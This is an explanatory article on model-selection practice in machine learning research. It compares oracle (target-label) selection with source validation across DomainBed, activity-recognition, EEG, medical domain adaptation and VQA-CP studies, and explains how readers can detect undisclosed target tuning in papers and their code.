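The gap matters most when a paper uses oracle results to argue for a new method. Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr, their gradient-variance penalty, on all seven DomainBed datasets. They state that their main results use oracle selection, and they report source-validated results in an appendix. The table compares both sets of results with ERM. Rotated MNIST contains digits rotated by six angles.

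| Dataset | ERM, source | Fishr, source | Gain | ERM, oracle | Fishr, oracle | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 52.0 | +0.5 | 57.8 | 68.8 | +11.0 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.8 | −0.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.8 | +0.3 | 77.6 | 78.2 | +0.6 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.5 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 86.9 | +0.2 |
| Office-Home | 66.5 | 67.8 | +1.3 | 66.4 | 68.2 | +1.8 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.4 | +1.3 | 53.0 | 53.6 | +0.6 |
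| DomainNet | 40.9 | 41.7 | +0.8 | 41.3 | 41.8 | +0.5 |
| Average | 66.6 | 67.1 | +0.6 | 68.7 | 70.8 | +2.1 |
| Average without Colored MNIST | 69.1 | 69.7 | +0.6 | 70.5 | 71.1 | +0.6 |

(Gains in the last two rows use unrounded averages.)

With oracle selection, Fishr leads ERM by 2.1 points on average. Colored MNIST accounts for 1.6 of those points, because Fishr gains 11 points on it and it is one of the seven datasets in the average. On the other six, Ramé and colleagues report oracle averages of 71.1% for Fishr and 70.5% for ERM.

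On those six datasets, oracle selection raises the scores of both Fishr and ERM by about 1.4 points, so Fishr's gain over ERM is 0.6 points with or without it. On Colored MNIST, the oracle adds 16.8 points to Fishr and 6.3 to ERM, which increases Fishr's gain from 0.5 points to 11.0.

Much of Fishr's gain on Colored MNIST depends on smoothing, which other methods could use too. Fishr uses small batches of images to estimate how gradients vary, then smooths the estimates with a moving average over training steps. Without the smoothing, its oracle score falls from 68.8% to 59.8%, only 2.0 points above ERM. When Ramé and colleagues added similar smoothing to V-REx, it scored 68.6%, almost the same as Fishr. Under source validation, both methods scored between 51.6% and 52.0% with or without smoothing, so a user without target labels would have seen no benefit.

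The 0.6-point gain without oracle selection is small but may be real. It exceeds the standard errors on Office-Home and DomainNet. On TerraIncognita, the 1.3-point gain is smaller than the standard error of either score (1.8 for ERM and 1.6 for Fishr).

The result also seems to depend on how the network was pretrained. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison on five datasets with source validation, starting from networks pretrained without class labels. They used two target domains per model on the two largest datasets. Fishr averaged 65.4% with one network, compared with 65.7% for ERM, and both averaged 71.8% with another. The size of the hyperparameter search and other parts of the setup also changed, so these results do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

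### The case for reporting oracle results

Ramé and colleagues defend their choice of main table by arguing that target data are important for deciding whether features that vary between domains remain useful on the target. The answer determines how strongly a method such as Fishr should discourage reliance on those features. The best penalty weight is small if they remain useful, in which case Fishr behaves like ERM, and large if they are misleading.

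They then give three objections to source validation:

1. Source validation can prefer a model that relies on a spurious feature, which in their view explains the poor results on Colored MNIST.
2. Models that perform equally well on source data can behave very differently on a target. They argue that source validation then favors weak penalties, and suggest that future benchmarks might consider calibration on the source data, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.
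3. Oracle selection is more realistic, because a user could easily label some target examples and would not deploy a model without checking it.

The weaknesses of source validation raised in the first two objections are real, and they are good reasons to look for another selection rule and to report an oracle result in the meantime. But a user without target labels can still expect only 67.1% from Fishr, not 70.8%.

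The third objection changes the task. Many users can label some target data, but they could then use the labels for training as well as for selection. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly argue that someone who wants to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect a small labeled set of cartoons. A fair test of the setting Ramé and colleagues describe would therefore include a baseline that trains on the same target labels, for example by refitting ERM's last layer.

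Checking one model before deployment also takes less labeled data than choosing the best of 20. With 100 labeled images, the measured accuracy of a model that is right half the time has a standard error of 5 points. A sample of that size is enough to discover that a model fails badly at a new camera location, but hardly enough to rank candidates a few points apart, even after accounting for the errors they share. DomainBed's oracle uses about 1,240 images per location on TerraIncognita.

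Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that both positions are reasonable and note that DomainBed limits the oracle's access to target data. They publish both tables for the same methods, so readers can compare them using the table that matches their own access to labels.

### One setting for several targets

DomainBed lets researchers pick different hyperparameters for each target domain. Yu and colleagues, citing the NICO++ dataset paper, object that this may not match real use, where one model has to work in many places. They measured how much the gap shrinks when researchers must use the same hyperparameters for several targets.

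They used DomainNet and NICO++, a set of 88,866 photographs in 60 classes whose six domains are surroundings such as grass, water and dim light. They divided each dataset's six domains into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other. The honest score was the target accuracy of the setting with the best source validation accuracy. The oracle score was the highest target accuracy of any setting, averaged over one, two or three target domains at a time.

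| Target domains | Gap, one target | Gap, two targets | Gap, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

With three targets instead of one, the gap fell by between 35% and 79%. The 79% decrease, in the last row, is only 0.39 points.

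The direction of the change follows from arithmetic. If a(m, d) is the accuracy of setting m on target d, then

max over m of [average over d of a(m, d)] ≤ average over d of [max over m of a(m, d)].

The left side allows one setting for all the targets, while the right side allows the best setting for each. The oracle's average therefore cannot rise when one setting must cover more targets. The honest score stays the same, so the gap cannot grow. The experiment measures how much the gap shrinks, which shows how much of it came from fitting settings to individual targets.

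When oracle selection picks one setting for several targets, it can also lower accuracy on one of them, even if the average gap is positive. In the first row, the setting with the best average over three targets scored 62.54% on real photographs, 1.79 points above the setting chosen without target data, but 10.81% on doodles, 0.28 points below it.

### Choosing checkpoints for activity recognition

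The gaps so far come from comparing whole training runs with different settings. Napoli and Borin measured how much accuracy depends on the choice of checkpoint alone, in models that recognize activities from phone sensors. The inputs are three-second recordings from the accelerometer and gyroscope, with 20 readings per second.

The study covered two kinds of domain change. In the cross-dataset setting, models trained on five phone datasets were tested on a sixth, so users, devices and recording procedures could all change. In the cross-position setting, the people and device stayed the same, but the phone moved to a new place on the body, such as from the waist to the shin. The change of position was harder, with plain ERM scoring about 68% across datasets and 48% across positions.

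The study crossed 13 training objectives, five ways of initializing the network and four versions of its architecture, using four network designs and three random seeds. HAROOD, the earlier sensor benchmark that reports both selection rules, had mainly compared training objectives on their own. Each run lasted 10,000 steps and was evaluated every 100 steps. From each run, source validation selected the checkpoint with the highest average accuracy on held-out people in the source domains, while the oracle selected the one with the highest target accuracy.

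The next table gives the average improvement over plain ERM, in percentage points, for ten leading combinations per network. "Components changed" counts how many of the three parts (objective, initialization and architecture) differ from plain ERM.

| Components changed | Datasets, source | Datasets, oracle | Positions, source | Positions, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.38 | 3.35 |
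| Two | 2.53 | 3.53 | 2.14 | 6.48 |
| Three | 2.31 | 4.31 | 2.00 | 7.61 |

The 53% and 26% recovery rates in the first section come from the last row. Source validation achieved 2.31 of the 4.31 points available across datasets and 2.00 of the 7.61 available across positions. The selection rule also affects whether a more complex method seems worth building. Under source validation, changing two components works slightly better than changing three, while under the oracle the third component adds 0.78 or 1.13 points.

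ResNet-SE-5, with three components changed, was 1.03 points below plain ERM across datasets when source validation chose its checkpoints and 2.80 points above it when the oracle chose them. Both results come from the same training runs, so some checkpoints did better on the target than the ones source validation chose.

The oracle's improvements may look larger than a better selection rule could achieve. The oracle selects and scores checkpoints on the same target recordings, and with about 100 checkpoints per run, the highest score is partly luck. The comparison may also have used a source-selected checkpoint for plain ERM. If so, the improvement would be smaller if the oracle selected ERM's checkpoint too.

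Target data may also have influenced the choice of combinations. Napoli and Borin rank a related list of the ten best combinations by target accuracy. If they picked the combinations for these averages the same way, even the source-validated improvements are somewhat optimistic. There are 19 ways to change one component, 96 ways to change two and 144 ways to change three, so the ten best in the lower rows would also come from larger pools.

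### Looking for a better source-only rule

If source validation fails to select good models, a rule that uses differences among the source domains might select them. Zaveri tested this idea in stages in the November 2026 study introduced earlier, keeping the data used to design a rule separate from the data used to judge it.

The first stage used PACS and product reviews from four categories, with the task of classifying each review as positive or negative. Zaveri compared ordinary source validation with holding out each source domain in turn, training on the rest, and giving equal weight to the average and worst accuracy on the held-out domains. Zaveri ran each search ten times, trying 100 settings each time.

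In the main comparison, the new rule lowered target accuracy by 0.12 points on PACS (95% interval −1.03 to +0.83) and by 0.34 points on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05), where it was worse in nine of the ten repetitions. Giving less weight to the worst domain raised the PACS result to 0.31 points above source validation, but that improvement came mainly from sketches, and the result on reviews remained negative.

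For the second stage, Zaveri openly used target labels to measure the accuracy of all 64 settings on each VLCS and Office-Home target, then designed the shortlist-and-rerank rule described in the first section from these results. The final test used TerraIncognita and SVIRO, a set of computer-generated pictures of car interiors with ten vehicle models as domains.

On the new datasets, the rule gained 0.44 points on TerraIncognita and lost 0.25 on SVIRO. The first section's average gain of about 0.10 weights the datasets equally. Weighting the 14 target domains equally instead gives a loss of about 0.05. Results on individual targets varied much more, from a gain of 2.7 points at camera location L38 to a loss of 4.3 on one vehicle model.

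The gain on TerraIncognita is small compared with the 5.5 points that oracle selection added to ERM's accuracy on that dataset in DomainBed. The comparison is only approximate, because Zaveri used a smaller network, shorter training and an accuracy measure that weights all classes equally. Zaveri also did not measure the target accuracy of every setting on the two new datasets, so the results cannot show how much a perfect selection rule would have raised accuracy on them.

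### When the gap changes a ranking

Switching from source validation to the oracle reverses the order of two methods only if the trailing method's selection gap is larger by more than its deficit. In DomainBed's first version, such reversals happen often on TerraIncognita and never on DomainNet. The table gives average target accuracy in percent, ordered by the source-validated results on TerraIncognita. Of the methods not yet described, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, GroupDRO gives more weight to domains with high error, and MLDG uses some source domains to simulate a new target during training.

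| Method | TerraIncognita, source | TerraIncognita, oracle | DomainNet, source | DomainNet, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 49.3 | 52.7 | 39.4 | 39.8 |
| Mixup | 48.9 | 52.9 | 39.6 | 40.3 |
| DANN | 48.4 | 51.6 | 38.4 | 38.3 |
| IRM | 47.9 | 50.9 | 35.7 | 36.0 |
| CDANN | 47.6 | 51.0 | 38.9 | 38.9 |
| ERM | 47.2 | 52.7 | 41.2 | 41.6 |
| GroupDRO | 47.0 | 53.1 | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| CORAL | 46.4 | 52.6 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
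| MLDG | 46.1 | 52.4 | 41.8 | 42.5 |

On DomainNet, the order is the same under both rules, except that two methods tie for first under source validation but not under the oracle. Source-validated scores span 8.1 points, while the gaps all lie between −0.1 and +0.7. On TerraIncognita, source-validated scores span only 3.2 points, and the gaps vary by about as much. Under the oracle, GroupDRO rises from seventh to first and IRM falls from fourth to last. The rank correlation between the two orders is close to zero.

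The selection rule accounts for at most part of this reordering, because the TerraIncognita scores are unstable even when the rule stays the same. Among these nine methods, MMD had the highest source-validated score in 2020, at 49.3%, and the lowest in the 2021 runs, at 42.2%.

Small differences in the selection gap can change the ranking of leading methods when their scores are close. On the six datasets other than Colored MNIST, Fishr leads CORAL by 0.1 points under oracle selection but trails it by 0.5 under source validation. Fishr and ERM have nearly equal gaps on these datasets, so Fishr's gain over ERM happens to be about the same under both selection methods. A reader with only the oracle results could not tell which of the two comparisons would hold under source validation.

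## How to find undisclosed target tuning in a paper and its code

Target labels can influence a published result in six ways, from choosing the architecture to choosing which epoch to report. Most of these leave some trace in the paper or its code. A reader with enough compute can also repeat the suspect step without target labels and measure how far the score falls.

### Six routes and their traces

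| Route | Trace | Rerun that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameters picked by target score | No validation set in the paper, or a script that sorts runs by test accuracy | Repeat the search and pick by source validation |
| Best test epoch reported | Code that keeps the highest test score of a run | Save every checkpoint and pick by source validation |
| Separate settings for each target | A configuration file with one entry per target and no rule behind the values | Repeat source validation separately for each target |
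| Search range narrowed after earlier target results | Ranges narrower than a testbed's defaults, with no reason given | Search the default ranges with the same number of trials |
| Settings copied from a paper that tuned on the target | Values identical to the earlier paper's, often to many digits | Run a new source-only search for every method |
| Architecture or augmentation chosen by target score | Design choices justified only by target accuracy | Choose among the same variants by source validation |

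Picking hyperparameters by target score is oracle selection, even if the paper doesn't call it that. Researchers can pick random seeds the same way. *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence for Cross-Subject Auditory-Evoked EEG Vowel Perception Decoding* (2026) lists selective seed reporting among the causes of optimistic results in research on EEG, which records brain activity through scalp electrodes. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried five seeds in *LibEER*, a benchmark and code library for recognizing emotions from EEG, and found that one model's performance varied by about 20%. Each seed also changed the data split, so that variation reflects differences in the split as well as randomness in training.

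To report the best test epoch, a researcher only has to score the model on the target after every epoch and keep the highest score. The only sign of this in the paper may be the phrase "best accuracy".

Separate settings for each target are legitimate if they were chosen by source validation, as in DomainBed, or if the paper discloses the tuning. Krueger and colleagues tuned IRM and V-REx separately for every harder version of Colored MNIST, and they state in the caption that they tuned each method to perform as well as possible. If a paper uses a penalty weight of 10 for the sketch target and 0.1 for the cartoon target without explanation, the reader can't tell how the weights were chosen.

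A narrowed search range is harder to spot, because the official search can follow a standard protocol exactly. Yu and colleagues point out that researchers have a good reason to narrow the range, since DomainBed trains 60 models for each method and target. Narrowing becomes a problem when researchers use target results to choose the range, as in the earlier sketch example. On the colored digits, the shape model has the advantage at penalty weights above about 20. A researcher who had learned this from target scores could start the range at 1,000 instead of DomainBed's 0.1, which would leave far fewer color models for source validation to select.

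A changed range isn't by itself evidence of target tuning. Yu and colleagues report that they lowered the range of one MMD setting from 0.1–10 to 0.01–1 because the training loss would not otherwise decrease. Anyone can check this reason without target labels.

When a paper copies settings from an earlier method, a reader has to inspect the earlier work too to find out whether its developers used target results. V-REx and Fishr, for example, inherited settings from IRM. For their photograph experiments, Krueger and colleagues also took the training schedule from the public code of Jigsaw, another earlier method.

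Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz count the choice among architecture variants as part of model selection. They also rule out some uses of prior knowledge on artificial datasets. For example, the domains of Rotated MNIST obviously differ by rotation, so adding rotated training images would defeat the purpose of the test. The equivalent mistake in EEG work is choosing the most informative electrodes using the full dataset. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends repeating that choice inside each training fold.

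Results from Yu and colleagues show roughly how much choosing one architectural option by target scores can raise reported accuracy. On VLCS, training a whole pretrained network gave an average target accuracy of 77.1%, and training only its last layer gave 76.0%. Someone who used target scores to pick the better option for each of the four targets could report about 78.2%, about a point more than training the whole network for every target. Yu and colleagues did not do this, and they published both sets of results.

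### The leak in rotating benchmarks

PACS papers usually report an average over four experiments, each with a different domain as the target. Photographs are therefore source data in three experiments and target data in the fourth. Running four separate searches can keep these roles apart in the code, but a researcher who has seen the results will still know them when designing the next version of the method.

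Suppose stronger augmentation raises accuracy on sketches from 74% to 77%, and the researcher adopts it for all four experiments. The new average includes a sketch score that the researcher used to choose the augmentation. Choosing by source validation accuracy alone does not fully avoid the problem. When sketches are the target, the validation images are photographs, paintings and cartoons. These are the targets of the other three experiments, so a design choice based on the validation images uses labels from those targets.

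Krueger and colleagues' appendix gives a strict rule against looking at any PACS results before choosing settings. The rule is right in principle, but the damage from breaking it depends on which results the researcher saw. Scores on sketches as the target domain show directly what helps on sketches. Validation accuracy on photographs, from a model also trained on photographs, is much weaker evidence of how a model would do if photographs were new to it.

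Information about the target domain also leaks from one paper to the next. Published tables show which techniques raise accuracy on each PACS domain, so researchers can know something about the target before they run any experiments. The same applies to EEG studies that test on each participant in turn.

Researchers can instead tune on another dataset, as Krueger and colleagues did with VLCS, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that the quality of the chosen settings depends on how closely that dataset resembles the test dataset.

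*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection* shows another way to limit the leak. Liu and colleagues' rule picks the checkpoint with the most reliable probabilities from those within half a point of the best source accuracy. They developed it on PACS source validation data without looking at target results, then fixed the half-point tolerance and the reliability measures before 360 runs on Office-Home and TerraIncognita. On those runs, target accuracy was 0.21 points higher than with ordinary source validation (95% interval −0.06 to +0.50). On PACS, it was 0.18 points lower. They label the PACS results as development results and disclose that they had not fixed the formula for combining the two reliability measures before the 360 runs, so a reader can tell which choices those runs tested and which they may have influenced.

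### Reading the paper

A reader can check a paper in this order, starting with the steps that take the least time.

1. **Find the stated selection rule.** It may be in an appendix or a table caption. *Meta-cognitive Multi-scale Hierarchical Reasoning for Motor Imagery Decoding* (2025), on recognizing imagined movements from EEG, has a clear one. The researchers trained on eight of nine people, set aside 20% of the training data, kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on that part, and tested it on the ninth person. If a paper has no such statement, its selection rule is unknown, which is not proof of target tuning.

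2. **Check that the rule covers every choice.** The rule in the EEG example settles the checkpoint, but not the learning rate or the network's size. The VLCS experiments of Krueger and colleagues show why this matters. They tuned the other settings on the target, but within each run they picked the epoch by validation accuracy. They disclosed both steps, but a paper that mentioned only the choice of epoch would appear to have used honest selection.

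3. **Check the baseline's rule and budget.** The same VLCS search covered two batch sizes, two learning rates and six penalty weights. That makes 24 settings for a method with a penalty, but only four for ERM, which has none. Baseline scores copied from older papers need particular care. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's own ERM reached 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best earlier method they list, probably in part because they used a larger network than most earlier work. A new method compared with an old ERM score could gain several points from the network alone.

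4. **Find the number that decides which model the code keeps.** This is the most direct check, and it often takes only a few minutes.

### Reading the code

The following invented training loop keeps the checkpoint with the best target score:

```python
best = 0
for epoch in range(100):
    train_one_epoch(model, source_train)
    acc = accuracy(model, target_test)
    if acc > best:
        best = acc
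        save(model, "best.pt")
print("Test accuracy:", best)
```

The corrected version uses source validation data inside the loop and scores the target once, after the choice:

```python
best = 0
for epoch in range(100):
    train_one_epoch(model, source_train)
    acc = accuracy(model, source_val)
    if acc > best:
        best = acc
        save(model, "best.pt")
model = load("best.pt")
print("Test accuracy:", accuracy(model, target_test))
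```

The first loop reports the highest of 100 target scores. Deleting its `save` line would not change the printed number, because `best` would still hold the maximum. A reader should trace the printed number back to the data it was computed from.

Variable names can be misleading. For example, `val_loader` might load the target domain, so the reader has to find the line that creates it. Early stopping can also use target labels without explicitly comparing saved models, and so can a learning-rate schedule that depends on the test loss. If the repository includes its history, older versions may contain search ranges or selection rules that the authors later changed.

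Sometimes the rule for choosing a checkpoint depends on an option that the user sets. If the user supplies a validation set, LibEER's code picks the checkpoint that does best on it. Otherwise, according to Liu and colleagues, the code takes the best test result during training as the final result. Two papers could therefore use the same library and differ in whether they tuned on the test data.

Researchers can compute test accuracy during training without using it to select a checkpoint. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) recorded validation and test accuracy every 200 steps, but selected the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy and reported its test accuracy, which is a legitimate way to select a checkpoint. Still, recording test scores lets researchers notice what works on the target, and readers cannot tell from the code whether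 they acted on it.

### Documented cases and audits

Colored MNIST is the best documented case in domain generalization. Krueger and colleagues and Kamath and colleagues give accounts of it, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* also reports that researchers used the benchmark's test environment for hyperparameter tuning or early stopping.

For other domain generalization benchmarks, the evidence consists mostly of gaps in what papers report. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point to papers that omit their selection rule, and Yu and colleagues write that before DomainBed there was "a chance" that researchers had selected models with test data. Neither paper estimates how often this happened.

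Kukhilava, Tsmindashvili and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, reviewed 216 papers from 2018 to 2023 and found no common protocol for dividing data into training, validation and test sets. In the LibEER study, Liu and colleagues write that many EEG emotion recognition studies report the best test result over all epochs, and that none of the original experiments they reproduced had separate training, validation and test sets.

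Liu and colleagues' reproduced accuracies averaged 3.85% below the published ones, but this gap does not measure the effect of test-set selection. They mainly blame missing details about models and experiments, and in some cases the public code did not match the paper. They also kept only popular models whose reproduced results came within 10% of the original, so the average leaves out the worst failures. The reproductions followed the original splits, which had no validation set, so LibEER's code would have reported the best test result too. In that case, the comparison did not remove test-set selection.

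A second set of LibEER results comes closer to a test. DGCNN, a network that treats electrodes as connected points, scored 89.5% on the SEED dataset in the reproduction, which used 60% of the data for training and 40% for testing. It scored 82.6% in the library's own benchmark, which also used 60% for training but split the rest between validation and testing. One would expect honest selection to lower the score, but the test data also changed, so selection may explain only part of the 6.9-point drop.

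Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, used the same training runs throughout and changed only how they selected checkpoints. They saved the model after each of 80 epochs and divided the test recordings into two pools. They chose the best checkpoint on one pool, scored it on both, then swapped the pools and averaged the results. The table shows how DGCNN's accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they chose among all 80 checkpoints instead of five.

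| Dataset and design | Recordings used for selection | Other test recordings |
|---|---|---|
| SEED, training and test in the same session | +6.24 | −1.24 |
| SEED, separate sessions | +8.06 | +4.47 |
| SEED-IV, separate sessions | +7.95 | +4.27 |
| SEED-V, separate sessions | +9.08 | +2.75 |

Within one session, none of the gain carried over to other recordings, so the higher score reflected a chance match with the recordings used for selection. Across sessions, 30% to 55% of the gain carried over, which showed that the checkpoints selected with target labels were better for that person's new session. A user without those labels would still not get this gain. When Suo and colleagues selected checkpoints using a separate validation session, increasing the number of checkpoints from five to 80 made no clear difference for either model they tested on any of the three datasets.

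This design is a good model for anyone who reruns published code, because it separates luck from real information about the target. A common shortcut is to compare the best test epoch with the last epoch. In an earlier SEED experiment by Suo and colleagues, that difference was 10.36 points, and they warn against treating it as a pure leakage penalty. It is the sum of two parts:

best test − last epoch = (best test − validation choice) + (validation choice − last epoch).

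Only the first part is the selection gap. The second is the difference in score between an honest selection rule and always using the last epoch. In LibEER's comparison of five models trained and tested on the same people, selecting the epoch on validation data scored an average of 0.9 points higher than using the last epoch on SEED-IV, and 2.9 points higher on another dataset, MAHNOB-HCI. Anyone using the shortcut would have counted those points as leakage.

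### Tuning that leaves no trace

Researchers can run a method on the target domain many times, settle on a design, and then publish clean code that uses source validation. That code would pass every check above. Suo and colleagues provide a tool that checks for problems such as overlapping data splits and steps in the wrong order. It worked on eleven artificial cases, but they note that this does not show how often it would detect undocumented use of data in real projects.

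A rerun also cannot prove target tuning. If a method's lead disappears under source validation, the lead depended on something in the original setup, which could be target tuning but could also be an unreported preprocessing step, a different software version or a lucky seed. The reader can fairly say that the published gain did not survive source validation, without claiming to know how the original model was selected.

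The most informative test for undisclosed tuning uses a target domain that the authors could not have consulted, such as a hospital or camera location whose data became available after they published the code. The method and the baseline should both run there with their selection rules unchanged. A smaller lead over the baseline would still not prove earlier tuning, because the new domain may differ from the sources in a way the method was not designed to handle.

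## Target labels used for tuning in domain adaptation and spurious-correlation research

Researchers in two neighboring fields have more information than those in domain generalization. In unsupervised domain adaptation, they may train on unlabeled target data. In research on spurious correlations, they often have a validation set that records the misleading feature of each example. Researchers in both fields have often chosen models using labels that the intended user would not have.

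### What unsupervised domain adaptation allows

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2021) gives the example of someone with labeled photographs of animals but only unlabeled drawings, who wants a model that works on drawings. The drawings can still help in training, for example by using DANN to align their features with those of the photographs.

Tuning on target labels violates the assumption in unsupervised domain adaptation that no target labels are available. Musgrave and colleagues point out that anyone who has labeled some target examples should also train on them, which makes the task semi-supervised adaptation.

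Researchers can instead choose models with validators, which are scores that need no target labels. The simplest is source validation. Another, DEV, gives more weight to source validation examples that resemble the target data. Information maximization (InfoMax) looks only at the model's predictions on target inputs:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

Each prediction is a list of class probabilities, and the entropy H is high when those probabilities are spread evenly. The score is therefore high when a model is confident about each image and uses all the classes about equally often. A model that confidently labels every cat a dog and every dog a cat scores as well as one that labels them all correctly.

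### The gap in medical imaging

*How Far from Clinical Deployment?* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, August 2026) tested 13 validators on 11 transfers between medical datasets. Five used brain scans to detect Alzheimer's disease, four used chest X-rays to detect pneumonia, and two used different kinds of retinal scan to detect glaucoma. Each transfer had eight or nine adaptation methods, with 150 checkpoints per method. The accuracies below weight the two classes equally.

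The checkpoints the oracle selected from all the methods averaged 84.5%, and those the best validator selected averaged 78.2%, a selection gap of 6.4 points when calculated from unrounded averages. The largest gap was 10.6 points, on a transfer to children's chest X-rays. Repeating that transfer with three other network designs gave gaps of 6.1 to 8.3 points.

However, the "best validator" differs from one transfer to the next, and finding it requires target labels. The 6.4-point gap is therefore between a full oracle and a weaker one. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the gap in real use can only be larger. In their full results, the best single validator over all eleven transfers was DEV-N, a variant of DEV, which averaged 74.2%, 10.4 points below the full oracle.

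Some of the gap is due to luck, because the oracle selects and scores checkpoints on the same target images. The brain-scan validation sets have only about 100 scans, so the measured accuracy of a model that is right 85% of the time has a standard error of about 3.6 points. On the X-ray and retinal transfers, which use much larger datasets, the gap to the best validator still averaged 5.6 points.

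### Does adaptation still help without the oracle?

Xiong and colleagues conclude that adaptation is often effective, based on oracle selection for both the adapted and unadapted models. The next table averages their full results over the eleven transfers, applying the same selection rule to both kinds of model.

| Selection rule | Unadapted model (%) | Adapted models, pooled (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
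| Oracle | 79.9 | 84.5 | +4.6 |
| Best validator for each transfer, found with target labels | 76.5 | 78.2 | +1.7 |
| DEV-N | 73.4 | 74.2 | +0.8 |
| Source validation | 73.8 | 73.3 | −0.5 |
| InfoMax | 74.2 | 71.5 | −2.8 |

(Gains use unrounded averages.)

Without target labels, the gain from adaptation nearly disappears or becomes a loss. When the oracle chose checkpoints within one method at a time, the methods averaged 81.5%, only 1.6 points above the unadapted model. The other 3.0 points of the oracle's 4.6-point gain came from using target labels to pick the method as well.

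Individual results also varied widely around the averages. With source validation, adaptation gained 12.5 points on the transfer from one X-ray dataset (LDD) to another (CRD), but lost 13.9 points in the opposite direction.

Committing to one method in advance can help, depending on the method. When InfoMax chose only among DANN's checkpoints, DANN averaged 76.2%, 2.0 points above the unadapted model. MMD, another long-established method, averaged 71.3%, 3.0 points below it. Validators are less reliable when comparing checkpoints from different methods than from a single method. In one brain-scan example, source validation had a rank correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy within a single method, but −0.04 among the ten highest-scoring checkpoints of every method.

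A few target labels help about as much as a good validator. Xiong and colleagues labeled a small part of the target validation set and chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on it. With labels for five brain scans, and for 1% of the images in the other transfers, the chosen checkpoints averaged 74.8%, slightly above those chosen by the validator DEV-N. With 25 scans and 5% of the images, they averaged 79.5%.

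*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) reports a stronger effect for models that keep adapting while in use. Choosing hyperparameters with 100 labeled target examples usually came within 1% of the oracle's accuracy. Replacing the oracle with label-free selection also changed the ranking of methods, favoring simple methods and those less sensitive to their hyperparameters.

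### An audit of papers and their code

Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 domain adaptation papers from major conferences between 2015 and 2021, of which 35 had official code. In 30 of the 35 repositories, the code selected models by accuracy on the full set of target labels. Two more used a subset of the labels, and one combined target accuracy with another score. The remaining two used no target labels.

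Few papers disclosed this. Of the 35 with code, 11 named a validator, and only two of those named the one in their code. Six papers named a validator that is designed for adaptation and needs no target labels, such as DEV, but the code for five of them used the oracle. Public code may differ from the code behind the published results, so the audit cannot show for certain how any one paper chose its models. But the audit is much stronger evidence of undisclosed target tuning than the missing selection rules in domain generalization papers.

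Musgrave and colleagues then reran methods from 20 papers using oracle selection, with 100 hyperparameter trials per method and task. The newer methods' lead over DANN shrank. Papers from 2021 had reported an average lead of 20.3 points for the best method on the Office-Home task where the lead was largest. In the new runs, the largest lead was 7.9 points. Both figures come from oracle selection, so the change reflects better-tuned baselines and other differences in setup, not the removal of target labels.

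The ranking of methods also changed. DANN, from 2016, averaged 65.7% on Office-Home, ahead of the later methods MCD (61.9%), VADA (62.2%) and SymNets (56.5%), which all scored below the unadapted model (62.6%). A simple method that only trains the model to make confident predictions on target data reached 66.7%.

Removing the oracle had a larger effect than most choices of method. Using InfoMax to select among all the methods' checkpoints, after filtering out those with poor source accuracy, gave an average target accuracy of 68.7% over eleven tasks, compared with 82.6% for the oracle. The 13.9-point gap is close to the 13.1-point gap for InfoMax in the medical study. Another validator, SND, gives high scores to models that place each target image's features close to those of many others. On every task, it selected a model no better than guessing, because a model that gives all images nearly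 the same features also scores highly.

These results are from 2021, but later work has not solved the problem. *SKADA-Bench* (2024), a benchmark covering several types of data, found that some methods lost up to 10% accuracy when hyperparameters were chosen with a realistic validator instead of target labels. It calls hyperparameter selection an open question.

### Visual question answering without a validation split

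In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, usually by picking from a list of more than a thousand answers. It can often guess the answer without using the image. For example, the answer to most questions that begin "Is there a" is "yes". The VQA-CP benchmark was meant to penalize such guessing. Its examples were grouped by answer and by the question's opening words, and each group was assigned entirely to training or testing, so that common answers in training became rare in the test.

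VQA-CP has official training and test splits but no validation split. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) found that, for most published methods, researchers therefore chose their models using the test split. Some justified this by correctly noting that questions held out from the training split would not reflect the changed answers, but a real user would not have the test answers.

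Methods could also exploit knowledge of how the benchmark was built. For each type of question, the answer frequencies in the test set are roughly the inverse of those in training. Teney and colleagues wrote a program that ignores the image, identifies the question type from the question's first few words, and picks an answer at random, favoring answers that were rare in training. It scored 83.3% on yes/no questions and 49.3% on number questions, while the best published scores in their comparison were 72.8% and 31.1%. On all other questions, the program scored almost zero.

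A researcher can exploit the inversion unintentionally. Teney and colleagues trained a network with a penalty for answers it could give without the right image, and compared two penalty weights. They also held out 8,000 training examples to measure in-distribution accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | No penalty | Weight 5 | Weight 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, all questions | 38.8 | 51.2 | 55.4 |
| Test, yes/no | 43.0 | 75.1 | 83.9 |
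| Test, numbers | 12.2 | 24.3 | 41.6 |
| Test, other questions | 44.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Held-out training data, all questions | 64.7 | 59.3 | 54.2 |

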